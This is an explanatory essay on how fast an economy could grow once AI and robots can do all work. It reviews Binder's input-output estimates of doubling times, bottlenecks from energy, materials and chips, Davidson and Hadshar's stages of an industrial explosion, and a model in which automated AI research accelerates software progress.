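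With these costs included, growth falls only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 a year. The economy then doubles in 1.2 years instead of 1.1.

Operating hours matter more than labour costs. Many plants stand idle at night and at weekends, but robots could work through those hours. If plants ran almost continuously, stopping only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, the same capital would produce more. Growth would rise to 0.79 a year, and the economy would double in ten and a half months. Running every plant for all 168 hours of the week would give 1.26, which Binder treats as a theoretical limit. Heavier use might wear machines out faster, but at near-continuous operation this would reduce growth by only about 0.025.

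Results for other industrial countries are comparable. In a simpler calculation with free labour and 45 industries, the rate is 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. Binder sets aside the much higher figures for Ireland and Britain because of problems in the data. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses other methods to estimate how quickly robots could double in number with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour. Its estimate is also on the order of a year, whereas the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years.

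These are doublings of physical output. Binder does not try to convert them into GDP, because prices would change drastically once machines could make almost everything.

### Where the AI labour goes

In the fastest-growing mix, a few industries that make capital goods account for most of the economy. The table lists the largest of them, with the costs of robots and computing included.

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share at maximum growth |
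|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | | 1.4% |
| Data centres | | 0.5% |

The first six industries grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. These shares are in today's prices, so they are only a rough guide to where AI labour would go. They suggest it would operate cranes and excavators, smelt metal, make parts, assemble equipment, and run the mines and power stations that supply those industries. None of it would do research, because the calculation takes technology as given.

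Many jobs that are hard to imagine machines doing don't affect the growth rate. A nursery buys furniture and electricity but sells nothing that a factory needs, so the fastest-growing mix contains no nurseries. Binder concludes that the rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace babysitters, singers, doctors or lawyers. Lawyers are a less clear case, because companies buy legal services, which the tables count as inputs to production, and an automated factory would probably still need contracts.

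The choice of mix also explains why this economy grows about twice as fast as the simple model with one kind of capital, which gave growth of 28% a year with everything reinvested, against 61% here. The simple model uses the average American ratio of capital to output, which includes all the capital that serves consumers. In the von Neumann calculation, new capital goes only where it helps to make more capital.

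Coarser tables capture less of this advantage. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that the rate with free labour falls from 0.61 to 0.57 when the table has 71 industries instead of 398. A broad category averages industries that reproduce their capital quickly with slower ones, so the calculation can't separate them. The paper also finds that today's economy would need several years to change over to the fastest-growing mix of industries, so the von Neumann rate describes growth after that change.

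### Costs, delays and materials

Robots and computing could be much more expensive than Binder assumes. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of both cuts growth from 0.56 to 0.33 at present operating hours (a doubling time of 2.1 years) and from 0.79 to 0.46 at near-continuous operation (1.5 years). Binder wrote in his August essay that a tenfold rise would not affect growth significantly, which seems inconsistent with a fall of about 40%. Carlsmith's range for the computing needed to match the brain also spans four orders of magnitude, so computing needs could exceed the central estimate by more than a factor of ten.

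Construction delays slow growth more when the economy is growing fast. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, output would rise almost fivefold over two years, so tying up materials in an unfinished factory for that long would forgo a great deal of growth. A delay of τ years has roughly the same effect as multiplying the capital required per unit of output by e^(gτ), where g is the growth rate. Faster growth increases this factor, which slows growth, so Binder repeats the calculation until the assumed and calculated growth rates agree.

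Delays of six months for structures and five weeks for equipment reduce growth from 0.79 to 0.66. Delays of two years for structures and six months for equipment reduce it to 0.46. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay is about half the construction time because builders don't commit all the materials on the first day, so a six-month delay corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build.

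Miners would also have to turn to poorer deposits. Copper is the most worrying of the bulk metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would require mining roughly the same amount again. The average ore contained 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% now. If the economy grew fivefold, miners would be working ore with 0.25% copper, which takes twice as much capital per tonne of copper. At around 0.1%, the metal is bound within the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it would take at least a hundred times as much energy.

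Poorer ores have little effect on growth because metal mining is a small part of the economy and iron, the most important metal, is plentiful. Binder estimates that they would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses.

Oil is a greater problem. The world has used about half of its recoverable oil, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and increasing it fivefold at least 2,500 billion. Gas and especially coal would last longer, but burning them on this scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

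Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth considerably. At near-continuous operation, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 if all energy comes from nuclear power, and to 0.45 if it comes from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, using projected costs for 2030. These figures leave out transmission and backup. Four hours of storage also wouldn't last through the night, so an economy relying on solar alone would probably grow even more slowly.

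The next table adds the main effects one after another. Each cell gives the growth rate, followed by the doubling time in years.

| | Present operating hours | Near-continuous operation | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.85 (0.8) | 1.38 (0.5) |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.79 (0.9) | 1.26 (0.6) |
| With costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 (1.4) | 0.70 (1.0) | 1.20 (0.6) |
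| With construction delays | 0.45 (1.5) | 0.59 (1.2) | 0.95 (0.7) |
| With some output consumed | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.32 (2.2) | 0.57 (1.2) |

The third row assumes that mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital as today. Binder intends this to cover poorer ores and a switch to other energy sources, but it is much milder than his estimates for a complete switch. If growth before delays were 0.45 instead of 0.70, the same construction delays would reduce it to about 0.40, a doubling every 1.7 years. An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would therefore probably take longer to double than the 1.2 years in the fourth row, even if it reinvested everything.

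### How much people consume

No real economy would reinvest everything. In the last row of the table, Binder uses a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The planner's best growth rate is (g − ρ) / η, where g is the von Neumann rate, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is close to zero, the planner reinvests almost everything when η is 1 and half when η is 2. Published estimates of η mostly fall between 1 and 2. The growth rates in the table fit an η of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 10% a year, a high discount rate that might suit a world in which people feared a catastrophe.

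In the August essay's simpler example, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. This implies a doubling time of about ten months with full reinvestment, close to the results for near-continuous operation before accounting for construction delays. At the rate of 0.59, which includes delays and costlier materials, an economy reinvesting half its output would double in about 28 months. If it had also given up fossil fuels, doubling would take about three and a half years.

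Binder thinks competition would push saving up. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years, and could turn that advantage into weapons. This seems plausible for rival governments but is less obvious for households, since people who owned machines that doubled in value every year or two might well spend more of their income.

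### Freezing technology

Most of the estimate's assumptions about technology are cautious. Today's factories suit an economy where labour is expensive and capital is cheap, the opposite of conditions in an automated economy. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines what would change if producers adapted to those conditions using only methods that exist or once existed.

Some existing capital, such as offices, payroll systems and vehicle cabs, serves only human workers. Without it, growth at near-continuous operation would be 0.88 a year, including construction delays. Binder is more confident about removing this capital than about the other changes he considers. Producers could also make equipment cheaper and less durable. Building a machine to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because by the end of its life the machine would be a negligible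 fraction of the capital stock.

Old methods might become useful again too. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could tie up less capital per tonne than a 2017 mill with five, so it would be the better choice if robots were cheap. Binder calculates that the von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with machinery. For 97 goods comparable across the decades, he included production methods from five years in the model. Combining this with the other changes gives a central estimate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

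That range is much less certain than the original estimate, because it depends on how far engineers could cut the durability of each kind of equipment and on comparisons between goods that have changed a lot since the 1940s. But it suggests that keeping to 2017 methods makes the estimate too slow.

However, the calculation does assume very rapid technical progress in one respect. It starts with robots that can already do any manual job in industry at a human pace and cost $30,000 each, and it holds technology fixed from then on.

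### Full automation and the supply of chips

The calculation also assumes that machines can do everything that industry needs. Binder argues that a few exceptions would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, displaced workers could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is just over four doublings, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

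This works if most people can learn the remaining tasks. If those tasks require rare skills, the shortage comes much sooner. The economists Jones and Tonetti expect hard-to-automate tasks to slow growth far more than Binder does, because the tasks that improve slowly limit output.

One reader of Binder's first post thought that doubling production of cutting-edge chips would probably be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doing this every year might be difficult with current technology. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that if chip plants take a long time to build, the economy can build more of them at once. He added that he had not investigated the matter in detail, and that one of the broader industries in his tables might contain a hidden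 bottleneck.

The reader still doubted that even massive spending could quickly expand such a complex industry, though he allowed that the obstacle might appear only at the fourth doubling. He has a point, because even a cheap input can hold up production if nothing can replace it. The von Neumann calculation assumes that doubling an industry's inputs doubles its output, which is a safe assumption for steel but not for a product that only a few factories in the world can make.

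Chip-making does depend on some very specialised equipment. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips, at about $300 million each. New production lines also turn out many defective chips at first, and engineers have to process real wafers to find the causes because thousands of steps interact in ways they don't fully understand. An AI system could analyse the results faster than people can, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed.

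The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* partly accounts for this by giving each industry its own construction time and adding a period for starting up chip plants. The growth rate comes to 0.68, close to the 0.63 that Binder gets from two uniform delays. But he assumes that AI would remove all regulatory delay and match the fastest construction times ever achieved, and he leaves out the long waiting lists for specialised equipment, which may be what limits an industry trying to double every year.

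Other forecasts of chip production assume a limit that full automation would remove. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep the total computing capacity built up by 2034 below 10^36 operations. AI that could do any human job could also do those people's work. Even 10^36 operations would be enough for trillions of AI workers, at 10^15 operations a second each.

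The importance of advanced chips depends largely on how much computing an AI worker needs. At Binder's central estimate, data centres make up half a percent of output, and the economy might get by with older kinds of chip, which another reader thought would be much easier to mass-produce. Binder concedes that if AI workers needed a thousand times as much computing, the cost could slow growth substantially. He expects that this would not last long, because the cost of running AI systems of a given ability keeps falling.

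### Possibility and likelihood

Estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow leave open whether anyone will build one. Vasco Grilo raised this objection when he reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Binder and Moorhouse, 2026). He thought Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Binder's first post partly accepts this. He writes that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only if full automation doesn't happen, which is a question about technology, not economics. His August essay goes further and argues that an industrial explosion would be very hard to prevent once AI could do the work. A US state that banned the robots would lose business to its neighbours, and a country that banned them would fall behind its rivals. Even an agreement between the United States and China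 would fail if any other country could import or develop the robots.

Input-output tables can't support these arguments about politics, and they can't show when AI will be able to do the work of a machinist or a builder. Binder thinks current systems are improving quickly but are not close to doing everything people can do at work, and he reports that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

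## Why the first doubling takes years and later ones may be faster

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already makes the mix of goods that lets it grow fastest, but the American economy makes mostly consumer goods and services. Six capital-goods industries would produce three-fifths of output in the fastest-growing economy, and they produce only about a tenth of American output today. If machines could do every job tomorrow, investors would want far more excavators, furnaces and machine tools than existing factories could make, so manufacturers would first have to build more factories.

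The two-industry economy of machinery and energy shows how this plays out. It makes 50 units of each good, people use 35 units of energy at home, and 28 new machines a year remain after replacements. Suppose people go on using 35 units. Making more machinery takes more energy, so the economy has to divide its new machines between the two industries. In the first year about 19 go to machinery and 9 to energy. Repeating the sum each year gives these outputs:

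| Year | Machinery | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 69 | 54 |
| 2 | 99 | 61 |
| 3 | 144 | 71 |
| 4 | 213 | 86 |
| 5 | 319 | 110 |
| 7 | 727 | 200 |
| 9 | 1,678 | 412 |

Energy takes 4.6 years to double the first time, 2.4 years the second and 1.9 years the third, with no change in technology. Growth speeds up because machinery, the only good that can expand either industry, rises from half of output to about 80%, close to its share in the fastest-growing mix.

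### A new sector inside the old economy

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with an even simpler model, in which investors build a fully automated sector next to the existing economy. The new sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the von Neumann rate g. The old economy has a constant output of Y a year and sends a fraction f of it to the new sector as investment. Capital therefore grows by

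dK/dt = gK + fY

Starting from nothing, the sector has this much capital after t years:

K = (fY / g)(e^(gt) − 1)

If it takes k units of capital to produce one unit of yearly output, the new sector matches the old economy when K reaches kY. Total output has then doubled. Solving for the time gives

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/f)

Binder sets k at 3, roughly the present American ratio. The table shows T in years.

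| Growth rate of the new sector | f = 13% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year | 6.9 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| 0.6 a year | 4.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 a year | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 |

The investment share has little effect on the doubling time, T. At a growth rate of 0.6, cutting the share from 13% to 0.1%, a factor of 130, less than triples T. The share appears only inside the logarithm, so investing a tenth as much adds at most 3.8 years, the time the sector takes to grow tenfold by itself. The growth rate also divides the whole expression, so halving it nearly doubles T when investment is small. If the new sector couldn't reproduce its own capital, T would be k/f, or 23 years at 13% and 3,000 years at 0.1%.

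Later doublings come faster in this model too. With 13% invested and a growth rate of 0.6, the second doubling of total output takes 1.8 years and the third takes 1.4, approaching the 1.2 years the new sector alone takes to double.

Binder takes 13% as a rough upper limit for f because the United States now spends that share of its output on structures, equipment and housing. Most of that spending replaces capital that has worn out, so if an economy diverted all of it, its old factories and houses would decay. At a more comfortable 5%, the formula gives six years.

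Setting k at 3 errs in the other direction. A sector that grows by 0.6 a year without outside help must produce at least 0.6 units of output per unit of capital, so k can't be more than about 1.7. With k at 1.7, the first doubling takes 3.6 years at 13%. With either correction, the first doubling still takes several years.

### Seventy-one industries

In his main model Binder tracks 71 industries, since solving it for all 398 would take too long. He imagines a planner who decides at every moment how much each industry produces and where the new capital goes. These limits apply:

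- No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows, though the planner may leave capital idle.
- Industries' purchases, consumption and investment together can't exceed output. In the earlier notation, x − Ax − c has to cover all investment, including replacements, where c is consumption.
- The planner can let old capital wear out but can't turn it back into the goods that went into it.
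- Consumption and net exports stay at today's level.

The planner tries to build as much capacity as possible, in the fastest-growing mix, by the end of the period. A different goal would change little, according to the turnpike theorem, which the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow published in 1958. If the target is distant enough, an economy does best to move to its fastest-growing mix first and turn towards the target only near the end, much as a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach a motorway.

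In the model, machinery and metals double within months because the economy now makes so little of them compared with what growth requires. Construction is somewhat slower. Utilities, which supply the energy, are the slowest because energy is already a large industry, so the economy has less slack to redirect to it, and because power stations need a lot of capital.

Binder measures the size of the economy by its energy output because every kind of production needs energy. The table shows how many years energy output takes to reach two, four and eight times today's level, assuming new capital starts working as soon as investors pay for it.

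| | Free labour, present hours | With robots and computing, present hours | With robots and computing, near-continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The third doubling takes between 1.1 and 1.5 years, only slightly longer than it would at the maximum growth rate, because by then the economy has nearly the right mix of industries.

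Energy is a cautious measure of growth because total output would double slightly earlier. In the near-continuous case, consumption stays constant while investment passes 60% of output by the second year. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, so total output at today's prices would by then be about twice its present level. But all the growth would be in capital goods, so people would be no better off. The figures also cover only the United States. If it produces about a quarter of world output, a doubling there would by itself raise gross world product by only a quarter.

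The model assumes a planner who foresees every shortage, which is a best case. Real investors would build some of the wrong factories and run short of transformers or machine tools. Binder lists two further simplifications. The model starts with a mature automated economy, which overstates early growth because builders would need time to learn automated construction and investors might hesitate. It also starts from today's mix of industries, which understates early growth because the economy will probably have shifted some way towards automation and capital goods by the time AI can do all work.

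He also tested whether the planner could speed up growth by scrapping existing capital. The United States has about $50 trillion of it, mostly housing, offices, shops, hospitals and other things that a fast-growing economy has too much of. Reusing the materials saves a few months at most, even if nothing is lost. People also still need most of those buildings, and houses are of little use for building factories.

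### Construction delays and saving

Construction delays matter more. Binder assumes an average of four to six months between paying for capital and using it, allowing six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment. In the near-continuous case, this delay raises energy's first doubling time from 2.4 years to about four.

At first, raising the saving rate above about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. The next table combines different delays and saving rates, again for near-continuous operation. Each cell gives the number of years to the first doubling of energy output, then the additional years to the second.

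| Highest saving rate | No delay | Half a year | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

According to Binder's summary, energy doubles in four to five years and then again in about half the time. The second doubling is that fast when people save heavily. But at a saving rate of 30% with a half-year delay, it takes 60% as long as the first, because saving limits growth even after the mix of industries has changed.

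The estimate of four to five years also depends on plants running day and night from the start. At present operating hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years without any delay, so a half-year delay would probably lengthen it to about six. Someone would have to staff the night shifts before there were many robots, and Binder expects in his August essay that people might. He describes an investment boom in which investors outbid others for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods rise, idle factories reopen, and more people may work in industry for a while. An observer might take this for an ordinary but very large boom.

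Abundance would come later. Binder estimates that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. He thinks this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation.

### How many robots

Robots are a small part of the build-up, and they limit growth less than energy and raw materials do. In the model, their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run almost continuously. At $30,000 each, the first 20 million would cost $600 billion, less than 2% of the capital that American industry uses now.

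Binder compares this with a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, which looked at the supply chains for humanoid robot parts. Epoch AI found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, and that the output of comparable, more mature robots has doubled every 10 to 16 months. Binder concludes that the early years of his model are "not manifestly insane".

This is fair, but the check is loose because Epoch AI's figure is for yearly production under aggressive assumptions about demand, while Binder's is for the number of robots in use. Manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025. Reaching 20 million in four years from that start would require doubling about every six months, roughly twice as fast as the comparable robots. The model may therefore be too optimistic about the first robot factories, though a delay of a year or two at that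 stage would matter less once robots were cheap and numerous.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

The discussion so far has assumed that technology stays fixed. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar let it improve and divide the resulting growth into three stages. They call their article a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

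In the first proposed stage, AI does the thinking and people do the physical work. Workers might wear phones or other sensors so that an AI system can monitor their work and advise them on each step. AI systems could use the same data to redesign whole factories and coordinate large projects. This stage could begin early because it doesn't require good robots.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. AI advice might make the average worker as productive as the best, a factor of about two, and better planning might do the same for the average firm, a factor of about three. The number of manual workers might also double as people lose office jobs. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that this could happen within a few years. A tenfold increase is more than three doublings, which would then occur before robots did most of the work.

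The factor of three for better-run firms looks high. Binder finds from US statistics that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. Management, research, information technology and workers' education explain about a third of the variation, and the rest comes from pricing, location and errors in measurement. This suggests a gain of perhaps 15–20% from running every plant well. Some of the gap between the two estimates may come from different measures of productivity.

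Doubling the number of manual workers also wouldn't double output, because the extra people would share the same machines. If labour has a weight of 0.6 in production, the doubling would raise output by about half. With both changes, the total is between three and four times today's output instead of ten. That would still be almost two doublings, and it would need more materials and energy, which take time to supply.

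The second stage begins when robots and other machines can do the physical work as well. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The network as a whole would reproduce itself, so no single robot would need to build another. Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the first robots to be humanoid, because most equipment is designed for human bodies, and later ones to take whatever shape is most efficient.

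One of two estimates of how quickly the number of robots would double at first compares what factories produce each year with what their physical capital is worth. US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of roughly two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, so the final estimate is about a year or less. Unlike Binder's tables, this calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers depend on.

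Their other estimate is based on how soon a robot would earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, since the factory lasts for many years. An economy that doubled its robots every year would have to build new factories just as quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one year because AI would make it cheaper to design and manage robot production.

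Davidson and Hadshar are right to give more weight to the estimate based on factories. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robots are only 1.4% of output, so how soon a robot pays for itself is weak evidence of how soon the whole economy can double. Davidson and Hadshar give the initial doubling time as around a year in the main text but a few years in the appendix. They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, but those industries could draw on a much larger economy for everything they needed.

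In the third stage, called nanotechnology, very small machines build things at the scale of atoms. Small things are generally quicker to build, and small organisms multiply faster than large ones.

### Redesign and learning

Some improvements would need no new inventions. Binder's estimate for redesigned production, a doubling every four to eight months, combines stronger and weaker evidence. The growth rate would be 1.12 a year, a doubling in about seven and a half months, if producers only removed the capital that serves human workers and revived old methods only for goods, such as metals, that Binder could compare in physical units. Estimates of 1.7 to 1.8, a doubling in under five months, also assume better management and less durable equipment, and rely on comparisons based on inflation-adjusted prices.

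All these rates assume that the economy keeps burning fossil fuels. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates a rate of 1.15, leaving out construction delays and the capital that serves human workers. If the same economy ran entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, the rate would fall to 0.48, a doubling every 1.4 years.

Producers also learn from experience, and Davidson and Hadshar expect this to make doublings progressively shorter. If machines become half as expensive to build, the same output buys twice as many, and the growth rate roughly doubles. The speed of this process depends on how much production has to expand before costs halve. They collected estimates from several sources:

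| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve costs |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| US economy as a whole | 3 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

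If this continued without limit, each doubling time would be shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, and together they would add up to a finite total, as they do in Roodman's model of the long record. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve with every three doublings. Output would be doubling every week in less than five years, but it would have to grow 140,000-fold to get there. If costs halved with every five doublings, reaching weekly doublings would take seven and a half years and a 380-million-fold expansion. If they halved with every doubling, it would take two years and a 52-fold expansion.

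To check whether the Earth has room for such growth, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 10^14 humanoid robots, each using as much energy as a human body. Since fewer than 100,000 exist, the number could grow by a factor of a billion, which is about 30 doublings. At that limit, the doubling time would be a few hours under their middle estimate of learning and a few days under their cautious one. Under their most aggressive estimate it would be less than a second, which is far beyond what the method can support.

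The calculation starts from humanoid robots, which are new and scarce. Steelworks, power stations and roads have been around much longer, so they have fewer doublings left before they reach the same limit. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and 5% of sunlight is about 10,000 terawatts, which allows only about nine doublings if energy use grows in line with output. Learning at the average rate for the US economy would then cut a one-year doubling time to about six and a half weeks, not a few hours. Davidson and Hadshar call other kinds of capital a major uncertainty, and say that any kind with a worse learning curve and no good substitute could slow the growth of the rest.

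Cheaper machines also do little to shorten the time it takes to build things. At a growth rate of g, a delay of τ years multiplies capital needs by e^(gτ), so the same delay raises them more when the economy grows faster. An economy that would grow at a rate of 1 a year without delays doubles about once a year with a half-year delay. If machines then became a hundred times as productive, it would double every two and a half days without the delay, but only every six weeks with it. The economy could double in days only if builders also finished factories in days.

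### Doublings of days or weeks

Davidson and Hadshar take their fastest figures from biology. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days under ideal conditions. Rats, the more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat days or weeks as the limit of what technology might achieve. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling.

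Flies and rats can reproduce this quickly, but they eat food that other organisms have made, and they don't have to mine ore or make turbines as an industrial economy does. Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* also disagreed about how much energy limits growth. A solar panel takes about a year to produce the energy used to make it, and an economy powered by such panels can't grow much faster than they replace that energy. One commenter answered that physics allows much shorter doubling times, since plants such as duckweed double within days.

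In his fourth part, Binder examines how energy payback time limits growth. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to build and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and no economy that depends on it can grow faster than 10% a day. Most of the material in today's panels is there to make them last for decades. With help from an AI model, Binder designed a thin, light system that only has to last a year. Its payback time is about ten days, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. He calculates that the system could double every 16 days, allowing for the factories that make it and the delays in building them. Doubling times across his designs range from about ten days to a month.

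This is more informative than the comparison with animals, because Binder adds up the materials and energy for each component. But the design relies on a type of perovskite solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It would also use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, although seawater could supply more iodine and other designs could do without caesium.

Binder's calculation covers only energy. If energy were free today, his maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would limit it instead. He thinks improved mining and smelting would keep up with much faster growth, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains. He gives no doubling time for an economy that includes them, and there is no nanotechnology industry to measure yet. His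 figure of ten days to a month is therefore a limit set by energy, not a forecast for the whole economy.

Doubling in a few months would need only known methods and much faster construction. Doubling in a few weeks would need technology that engineers can partly specify but have not built, and doubling any faster would need machines for which the only model so far is living things. How soon these doubling times could be reached depends on research. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over cognitive work, including AI research, before physical work, because cognitive tasks are less varied, produce far more data to learn from and are done entirely on computers. If so, the first robot factories might start with better technology than today's, and their first doubling could take less than a year.

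## The case that AI doing AI research comes first and matters most

Some forecasters expect most early AI labour to go into AI research, mainly because an AI company can use a better AI system as soon as it is ready, while a robot factory takes months or years to build.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a recent case for this view. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software, which they define as the data, algorithms, code and working methods that go into AI. They expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, because it happens on computers, its results are often easy to measure, and the companies know their own work best. Automating it also gives a company a large lead over its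 competitors.

The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that the company would use all its capacity for research instead of selling it.

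People who hold this view usually measure takeoff by the speed of AI progress, for example by how many years of progress at today's pace happen in one year. In 80,000 Hours' comparison, those who stress AI research expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by accelerating industrial growth, while those who stress chips and robots expect everything to speed up gradually over 5 to 20 years.

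### The feedback loop as an equation

Chan and colleagues describe software progress with an equation that economists use to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) E^l

A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent l measures the returns to more labour. If l is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. A lower l means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the same researchers add the same absolute amount to A each year, so the percentage growth rate halves every time A doubles.

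Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

g = A^(−b) E^l

As long as people do the research, g stays constant only if research labour, E, grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. This requires l times the growth rate of E to equal b times the growth rate of A, so software grows l/b times as fast as research labour. The ratio l/b is r, the returns to research effort.

Under full automation, research labour depends on the software itself. When AI systems become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

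g = cA^(l−b)

where c is another constant. If l is greater than b, so that r is above 1, growth gets faster as software improves. If they are equal, growth stays constant, and if l is smaller, it fades.

The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is safest for improvements that make AI cheaper to run. Many improvements make it cheaper to train a system of a given ability, which gives the company better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues still assume that effective labour rises in proportion in this case, but call the assumption potentially questionable. Ho and Whitfill make the related point that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have had little effect on the world.

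The philosopher Toby Ord therefore calls the process in such models a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that yielded more.

### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues give an example in which l is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so l − b is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each one takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency.

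| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 |

After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is 512 times as good as at the start and improves more than ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Those nine doublings would have taken 40 months at the original pace. This overall speedup is not far from Tom Davidson's central estimate, reported by 80,000 Hours, of three years of progress in one year, with ten years possible. Three years of progress would turn 10 million AI researchers into about 270 million.

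If the pattern continued, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the next seven weeks. The formula must therefore stop working at some point, which could come before or after the ninth doubling.

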